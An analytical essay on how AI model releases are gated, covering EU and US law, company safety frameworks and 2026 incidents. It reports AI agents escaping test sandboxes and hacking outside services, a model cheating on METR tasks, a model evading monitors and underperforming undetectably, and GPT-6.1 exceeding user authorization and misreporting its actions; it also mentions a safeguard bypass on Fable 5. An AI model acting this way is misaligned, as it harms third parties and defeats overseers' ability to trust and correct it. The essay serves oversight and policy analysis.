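The European Union's AI Act comes with a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The developer still makes the go/no-go decision, but Measure 4.2 requires signatories to base it on whether they consider the "systemic risks" acceptable. The measure applies to developing and using a model as well as releasing it. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define who is responsible for owning, monitoring and overseeing these risks.

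Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission has to find a reason to act.

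The first test of these powers may come soon. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research. If they are right, the Commission might have power over a released model but not over the tests where these incidents happened.

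Three American states have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe their main requirements.

| State | Main duties of large developers | Approval needed before release? |
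|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois | Duties similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |

California can fine an AI developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model without certain safeguards, releasing it without them would therefore break the law. This is a weak restraint, because the company writes the framework and can revise it. Stelling and colleagues also point out that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The maximum fine is also small, about a millionth of the $965 billion at which investors recently valued Anthropic.

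These laws are modest because the stricter proposals failed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that most of the state bills that passed mirrored what the industry was already doing. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override all three laws for three years and require developers to report incidents to federal regulators.

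A company that wants to launch a rocket from the United States faces a much stricter system. The FAA can refuse it a license before anyone is in danger, and the company knows in advance which conditions it has to meet.

### How Washington blocked a model in June 2026

The US government has already taken a frontier model off the market, although Congress has never passed a law for that purpose. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary program for testing frontier models. The order stated that it did not authorize any mandatory licensing or approval before release.

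Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it had to shut the models off for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter. Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. The model was built on Mythos, and the safeguards were supposed to keep users away from Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique worked in only one narrow case and could probably get similar help from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no ban. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

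White House officials at first told WIRED that Anthropic could release the models again only if it guaranteed that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts doubted that this was possible. The developer of a dangerous technology should bear the burden of proof, as Anthropic did here, but the required proof was unattainable. Launch regulators accept a small, stated risk rather than demand certainty.

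The government then accepted less than it had wanted. It partly restored access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 was available again around the end of the month. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Other developers could not use that as a standard to prepare for.

Also on June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. In July it received permission for a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a request is hardly voluntary when the government has just shut down a competitor's product. The center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes the administration, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may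 have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of limits on the president.

There was also reason to suspect that the government had singled out Anthropic, which had been fighting the Pentagon since early 2026 over the company's refusal to allow some military uses of its models. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about national security. Published criteria would have made that easier to judge.

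The administration finished its testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covered. The federal government can stop a release in practice, but developers and the public do not know when it will.

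### Proposals for a legal veto

Two days before the export controls, Anthropic had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. These developers would have to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and regularly hire an independent evaluator.

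One option in the proposal is to let a federal agency act in four situations:

- the developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator did not get enough time or access
- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place

The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from releasing more models until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model already in use. The proposal suggests that, to prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court, treat equally capable models alike, and act only on the four listed grounds, never on its own view of the risk. In an emergency, it might be able to act first and seek a court's approval afterward.

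OpenAI published a competing blueprint the same month. It would require developers to submit models for evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, before release. But the center could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline the developer could go ahead. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the requirement would only be as strong as the center's staffing. The deadline protects companies from a slow agency, but it also allows them to release a model before testing is finished, whereas a rocket company cannot launch while its license application is pending.

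Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics of a government veto would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its lead, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Strict rules could favor large companies, which can more easily afford evaluators and lawyers. The spending thresholds would exempt most startups, but a company would still face the full cost once it grew big enough to compete with the leaders.

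A second objection is that nobody can yet do the evaluations well. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI's blueprint would have the federal center develop methods with the companies it tests. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluators does not exist. It proposes licensing and rating evaluators, and perhaps assigning them at random so that companies cannot choose the most lenient. Khan suggests that government staff could do the evaluations themselves, since there are only about five frontier developers.

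The events of June make political abuse a more credible danger. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could block one company's model while approving a rival's, perhaps one his family had invested in. It still wants Congress to let the president restrict models temporarily, with public disclosure, access to the courts, and possibly a way for Congress to overrule him. LawAI, a legal research group, also concluded from the June ban that the country urgently needs a federal law. The government already blocks models informally, and a statute would make it easier to hold to account, so the risk of abuse is a better argument for strict limits on the president's power than for having no law.

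Anthropic's proposal would still be weaker than a launch license. Evaluators would mainly review reports that developers publish every six months, so the public could be using a model before any outsider had judged it. The proposal also differs from a license when an evaluator has plenty of time and access but still can't tell whether a model is safe. If the agency could act only on the four grounds, it could not stop that model unless the evaluator treated the uncertainty itself as a significant risk.

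## Competition and deadlines in AI release decisions

The executives who approve AI releases also have to keep up with rivals. NASA's managers had a flight schedule they could not meet, and it drew effort away from fixing the booster seals. AI companies also set their own launch dates, but a company that waits may see a competitor release a similar model first. There is good evidence that OpenAI shortened its safety tests in 2024 and 2025, but much less evidence that this changed any decision. OpenAI and Anthropic have also written release rules that take competitors into account.

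### Shortened testing at OpenAI

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big opportunity to apply its Preparedness Framework. Staff tested the model for catastrophic risk in a single week, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. A Washington Post report, republished by the Sun Journal, cited three people who said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to meet a date set by the company's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

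OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A representative of the team that ran the tests said that a week had been enough to complete them, although the timing was "squeezed". In April the representative and the company's leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

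This was a sensible precaution, because a bad result would not have cancelled the launch. But the Safety Advisory Group knew it would have limited time to analyze the results, which made a subtle problem easier to miss. Employees expected the model to pass, and the Post did not report that they were wrong.

OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. In April 2025, however, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to test its models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter. Testing had taken six months for GPT-4 but days for the new o3 model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. They also said the company had used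 its most demanding test method only on older, weaker models. That method involves retraining a model on specialized data to see how dangerous it could become.

OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The contrast between six months and a few days overstates the change. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and repeating months of work for every small improvement would make little sense.

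Outside evaluators were also short of time, which automation does not explain. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported METR's statement that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple tools. METR expected that more effort could have brought out better performance. Hurried tests therefore tend to make a model look safer than it is.

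In January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would move up some releases in response to a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Fortune (2025). In the case of GPT-4o, the Post's sources blamed a deadline from OpenAI's leaders, but it is unclear whether the leaders chose it because of a rival.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. At an international summit in 2024, Google had promised to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks. On April 3, its head of product for Gemini said there was no card yet because the release was "experimental", according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful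 AI.

Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 about three weeks after the model's release. One governance expert called the card "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and promised a fuller technical report with the final version. A longer report appeared in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Google DeepMind replied that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

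The dispute shows how a company can weaken a gate by choosing what counts as a release. Google offered a model to the whole public but treated the real release as still to come, whereas a rocket has launched once it leaves the pad, even if the flight is called experimental. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. The late document does not show that Google skipped or rushed the tests, and there is no proof that competition caused the delay, although Google was advertising that the model beat its rivals by "meaningful margins".

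OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. That was more defensible, because OpenAI already had stronger models on the market. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

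### Testing in 2026

There is less public information about testing time in 2026. METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26. METR listed what OpenAI had provided, including access to the model's unedited reasoning, but did not state how long the evaluation took.

The evaluation ran into a problem that more time alone might not have solved. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted the cheating:

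| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still judged the model to be below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI shared and on the general trend in AI abilities. It also warned that a future model might learn to hide bad behavior from OpenAI's monitoring. METR wrote that checking for this was impossible "in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

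Earlier access would help with both problems. In September, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, when a launch date is further off. It named no partners and set no terms then, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the November agreements with METR and three other evaluators fell short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

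Outsiders may not hear about it if evaluators still have too little time. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets. Requiring every evaluation to state how many days the testers had would reveal no secrets and make it easier to see whether the problems of 2024 and 2025 have continued.

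### How OpenAI can respond to a less careful rival

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own requirements because of what a competitor does. The clause applies if another developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only if it:

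- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim

These conditions are stricter than some of the criticism suggested. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded to the new framework by saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Under the third condition, OpenAI could not simply copy a careless rival. If every company followed the same clause, the others would all stay more careful than the one that started the decline. But the least careful developer would still set the minimum, which could be very low.

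The first condition is the most important, and whether OpenAI can meet it depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will probably use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so once such a model is available, a second one may add little danger. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that causes harm on its own. One of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the damage would have been the same however careless other developers were. The clause still covers all three areas in the framework, including AI self-improvement.

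The Safety Advisory Group also weighs the "baseline risk" from competitors' models in ordinary releases. This provision does not require a public acknowledgement or a comparison with the rival's safeguards, so OpenAI could give some weight to a competitor's behavior without using the formal clause.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it announced a rewrite of the framework, which could keep, tighten or drop the clause.

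### Anthropic's competitor commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has always had some kind of exception for competitors, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2023 policy mentioned only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic used to begin with strict requirements that it could relax if others were less careful, but under the February 2026 version it begins with more modest promises and adds to them if others are careful or if it has a clear lead.

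Appendix A of Anthropic's current policy lists the promises that depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it still believes it has a significant lead |
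| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

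The table leaves out the most worrying situation, in which Anthropic has a close rival that is careless. Neither promise to delay applies if even one such company exists. They also don't apply when Anthropic is uncertain, because each requires clear or strong evidence about other companies, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack this information. It adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but nobody could show that it had broken this statement of intent.

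If Anthropic goes ahead when the risk from the whole industry is high, it may argue partly that its own models add little risk. That can require approval from the board and the trust. The Risk Report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how much the comparison mattered to the decision, state the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

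Each company's estimate of its own marginal risk can be accurate and still understate the risk the companies create together. Suppose one poorly guarded model would create a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic attack, and further models would add almost nothing because the attackers need only one. If five companies have released such models, each can correctly say that withdrawing its own would make almost no difference, even though together they are responsible for the entire 5 percent. This is why Anthropic describes the situation as a collective action problem.

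### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on the new policy, defends this position in detail in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity.

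Karnofsky argues that if a leading AI company paused to set an example, at least some of the companies close behind would treat the pause as an opportunity. It might not alarm governments either, because a developer can go a long time without being able to show that a model is safe or convince anyone that it is dangerous. More than nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, and despite an expensive randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the weapons risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic had stopped work during that time, most people would have seen it as a false alarm.

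Karnofsky also describes how Anthropic's old promise to pause affected judgments inside the company. Its leaders thought its models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. People understood the policy to require protecting those models against governments' hackers, which could have meant pausing for years, so declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have been extremely damaging. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, but did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions.

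This is some of the best evidence that competition can distort safety assessments, because it comes from someone who took part in them. It also supports Karnofsky's case for the change. Assessors have a strong reason to avoid a finding of danger if it would stop a company for years. NASA's O-ring reviews had a similar weakness, because admitting that the joint was unacceptable would have grounded the fleet.

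### A limit that moves with the competition

The main objection is that a criterion cannot stop a release if the company loosens it whenever its competitors loosen theirs. A wind speed limit would be useless if NASA raised it each time another space agency launched in stronger winds. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the company's clause showed that "competitive pressure—not safety" governed its decisions.

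Williams and Freund share part of this concern. They expect that dropping the promise to pause has made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. A pause would also have been a credible warning, whereas a report that admits high risk while justifying a release will get less attention. They still concluded that being honest about these limits was better than leaving in place a promise Anthropic probably would not have carried out.

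The competitor clauses are honest, but an honest policy can still be a weak check on releases. The clauses require companies to explain themselves, and OpenAI's also limits how far the company can go. Anthropic's appendix does not set a firm limit for the situation where the company would most need one, when a careless rival is close behind.

The argument against stopping alone is also much stronger for long pauses than for short ones. A company that stops for two years could lose its place among the leaders, but most of the documented problems involved days or weeks, such as the single week of tests for GPT-4o and the three-week wait for Google's model card. OpenAI probably would not have lost its influence over AI safety by testing GPT-4o for another two weeks. Competition does not make every delay impossible. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed Astra because hackers might use it, as The Philadelphia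 Inquirer (2026) reported.

### How the pressure differs from NASA's

OpenAI's leaders chose the launch date for GPT-4o, and NASA set its own flight schedule. In both organizations, people had to fit safety work around dates that others had set. NASA could have relieved the pressure by planning fewer flights. An AI company can postpone its own release, but it can't control when its competitors release their models.

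A rival's release can reduce the additional harm from releasing a similar AI model, at least when the danger is misuse. In contrast, Challenger would have been no safer for its crew if another country had launched astronauts on a dangerous rocket. Marginal risk is therefore a legitimate consideration for AI developers in a way it never was for NASA. It is also harder to check than the risk of a single model, because outsiders would have to know how dangerous both companies' models are and how well each company's safeguards work.

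Congress and the White House encouraged NASA to fly more often, whereas the Trump administration asked OpenAI to approve access to GPT-5.6 one customer at a time, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). But a request to one company leaves its rivals free to continue. The FAA's launch rules apply to every operator it licenses, so a careful rocket company does not have to worry about losing business to an American competitor that ignores them. Williams and Freund pointed out in early 2026 that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should campaign harder for rules of this kind. Anthropic did so in June, when it proposed a government veto.

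## AI models held back, released and cancelled, July to December 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services, which it did not name. The harm occurred during testing, before any release gate applied. Over the next five months, OpenAI and Anthropic put holds on training, testing and internal use as well as on releases.

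### Harm during testing

OpenAI had focused its monitoring on its largest training runs and on the models its staff used, because it considered these the riskiest activities. It acknowledged in August that it had not monitored every test in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that tests run after the attack suggest the safeguards on the company's released products would have prevented it. The public was therefore using better-protected models than those in OpenAI's own test environment.

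METR had warned about this eighteen months earlier in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It argued that a company's own use of a model could lead to misuse or loss of control, and that thieves could steal an unreleased model's weights. METR wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it and to test for dangerous abilities earlier.

Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests, but they did not have to escape because they had internet access by mistake (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Models from Google, Meta and other companies also got out of their test environments that summer, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

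OpenAI let some staff use a model trained for tasks that take hours or days, then paused access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on July 20, reports that the model failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had missed. In one case, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then uploaded its work to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI noted that earlier models had stopped at that point. The company used these failures to design new tests, but it learned about them only because the model had already broken out.

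After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Engineers then reviewed the halted work item by item and let each item resume once it met new security controls. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The burden of proof was on those who wanted to continue, since nobody had to show that a particular run was dangerous before stopping it.

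### Holding Astra back because of doubt

On the evening of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal test results and expert judgment, and announced it the next day. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

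OpenAI made this decision itself. Its framework gives the final say to the chief executive or a delegate, and a White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing the release of one of its own models because of what it could do in cyberattacks. OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra, which made the delay easier to accept than one just before a launch.

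On August 18, OpenAI said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Before starting it, the company wanted to study smaller runs, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the models were aligned, meaning they behave as their developers intend. Many other tests and training runs also stayed paused while engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

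The August announcement also set a rule for alarms. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The time limits are fairly loose, however. The alert may take 30 minutes to arrive, so about an hour could pass before staff pause anything. The long-running model took about that long to find a way out of its sandbox.

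OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, after putting the new safety and security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments. Neither the August 18 announcement nor Path to Astra gave a figure for how much evidence of alignment was enough, so outsiders could not check whether the run had met the condition.

### The case for releasing Astra

On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. In the same announcement, it judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the standard its framework sets for a release.

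The evidence about Astra's abilities was strong. The model scored 100 percent on a test of writing attacks for known security flaws. It might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI's staff built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before, which it could not have done by remembering published answers. In separate sessions led by experts, it broke through the defenses of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system, again using flaws it had discovered.

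OpenAI compared Astra's safeguards and behavior with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous top model:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused in tests of cyber "jailbreaks", attempts to get around a model's refusals | 59% | 91.5% |
| "Honeypot" tests in which the model tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task | 56% | None |
| Flags for more serious misbehavior in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |
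| Ease of monitoring through the model's written reasoning | Baseline | Worse |

The last two rows come from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release on September 3. OpenAI gave Astra first to a limited set of organizations, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities, and a wider program for cyber defenders was planned for later.

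OpenAI also kept monitoring Astra after the release, using a system that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that looks unauthorized. ChatGPT users may then have to review the action before the model continues. OpenAI warned that the system would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

### What the evidence left open

The rise in refusals from 59 to 91.5 percent is a big improvement, but the model still didn't refuse 8.5 percent of the test requests. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰), compared with over 99 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attempts are not independent, however, and an answer that isn't a refusal may not be useful. OpenAI also has other safeguards, including classifiers that screen for misuse and stricter limits for accounts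 it considers risky. The refusal rate alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the whole system is safe enough, and the framework sets no minimum for it.

The honeypot result has a similar limit. A model that misbehaved in 3 percent of cases would have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 100 independent tests without misbehaving. OpenAI also based the tests on the evaluation that the agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. Checking for a known failure makes sense, but a good result is weaker evidence about situations that nobody has thought of.

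The most troubling finding was that Astra had become harder to monitor. OpenAI reads a model's written reasoning partly to catch bad intentions, and Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI pointed out that it had told the model to hide in most of these tests, and that Astra broke safety rules less often overall.

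That reassurance is partly circular. Monitoring matters less if a model is well aligned, but part of the evidence that Astra is well aligned comes from tests it might be able to manipulate. According to the AI newsletter Transformer, OpenAI conceded in its safety report on Astra that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." Transformer also quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he was "very worried" that Astra was already doing this on some safety tasks.

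Outsiders had little time to assess any of this before the release. They learned on September 1 that Astra was at the Critical level, and OpenAI published the full safety report only at launch, two days later. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, found that the report did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run its tests (Fortune, 2026).

The timing also weakened the framework's rule that development of a Critical model must halt until OpenAI has specified the necessary safeguards. OpenAI made the Critical finding on the same day that it declared the safeguards adequate, so the rule never clearly applied. It had paused much of the work anyway, which is more important than the formal label. But it announced the standard together with the finding that Astra met it, and a standard is more convincing if it is published before anyone knows the result.

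### The second training pause

On the weekend of September 19, about three weeks after the large training run resumed, OpenAI's agents again escaped from a secure environment. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) described an agent that bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions during a training run and reached a public chatbot service.

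After the second escape, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models while it improved security again, even though this delayed its most valuable work. Reaching a chatbot sounds less serious than hacking other companies, and a team under pressure might have accepted the escape as a minor recurrence, as NASA's managers did with O-ring damage.

But the August decision to resume now looks premature, or at least based on incomplete tests. Mulloy had likewise relied on a stronger leak check after flight 51-B, and the seals kept eroding. In both cases, people fixed the cause they knew about and took this as evidence that the problem was solved. OpenAI's check was better than Marshall's because it attacked its own environments to look for weaknesses, but a model still escaped.

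### GPT-6.1 Astra

Days later, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what users had authorized and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

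The two failures are worse together. A user can undo the damage or stop giving an agent access if it exceeds its authority but reports this honestly, but may not know there is anything to undo if it also misreports its actions. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

It is unclear whether GPT-6.1 exceeded a limit that OpenAI had written down in advance. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards, but version 2 of the Preparedness Framework sets no numerical limit for either kind of behavior. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance program at Oxford, said OpenAI had not publicly stated what staying within scope and authorization meant. His comments and Baronchelli's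 appear in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

Either way, OpenAI was right to hold the model back. But if its leaders decided only after seeing the results that they were unacceptable, we can infer little from the decision about what they will do next time. Barez welcomed the decision and wanted independent oversight of how companies make such decisions. Baronchelli noted that people could not tell from the published information how likely the model was to cause harm.

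Comparing a model with its predecessor is a weak substitute for a fixed limit, because a model no worse than the last one would pass even if the last one was already too dangerous. NASA's tank managers made this mistake with foam in 2002. For GPT-6.1, the comparison led to the more cautious result because the new model was worse than its predecessor.

OpenAI did not treat every decline as disqualifying. It released GPT-6 Astra, which was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, four weeks before holding back GPT-6.1 for declining on two other measures. The difference may be justified, because GPT-6 Astra's behavior had improved and only OpenAI's ability to detect misbehavior had declined, whereas GPT-6.1's behavior had worsened. A written rule would state which declines block a release and how large they must be.

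News outlets described the decision differently. Gangwar, Moon and Kanchwala wrote that OpenAI had cancelled or scrapped the release. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay, and Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) called it a postponement.

GPT-6.1 is better described as cancelled, and the improvements customers expected from it as delayed. By early December, OpenAI's most capable public model was GPT-6.2 Astra. Engineers can replace a faulty valve and still have the same rocket, but developers usually correct a model's behavior by training it further, which can change it in other ways. The retrained model therefore needs a new assessment, even if it keeps the old name.

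A fair test of GPT-6.2 would start with the two evaluations on which GPT-6.1's scores had fallen. Better scores on those would not be enough, because, as Barez warned, training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily fix the cause. OpenAI would also need to show improvement on tasks it had not trained the model on. The company had not published a pass mark for GPT-6.1, so outsiders could not use one to judge GPT-6.2.

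### Anthropic's holds in November

Anthropic announced its own delays on November 30. The most unusual was to its next model, which it had not begun to train. The company postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text and other data, by at least six weeks, until January. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic wanted the time to work on safety and security. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that the company could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January."

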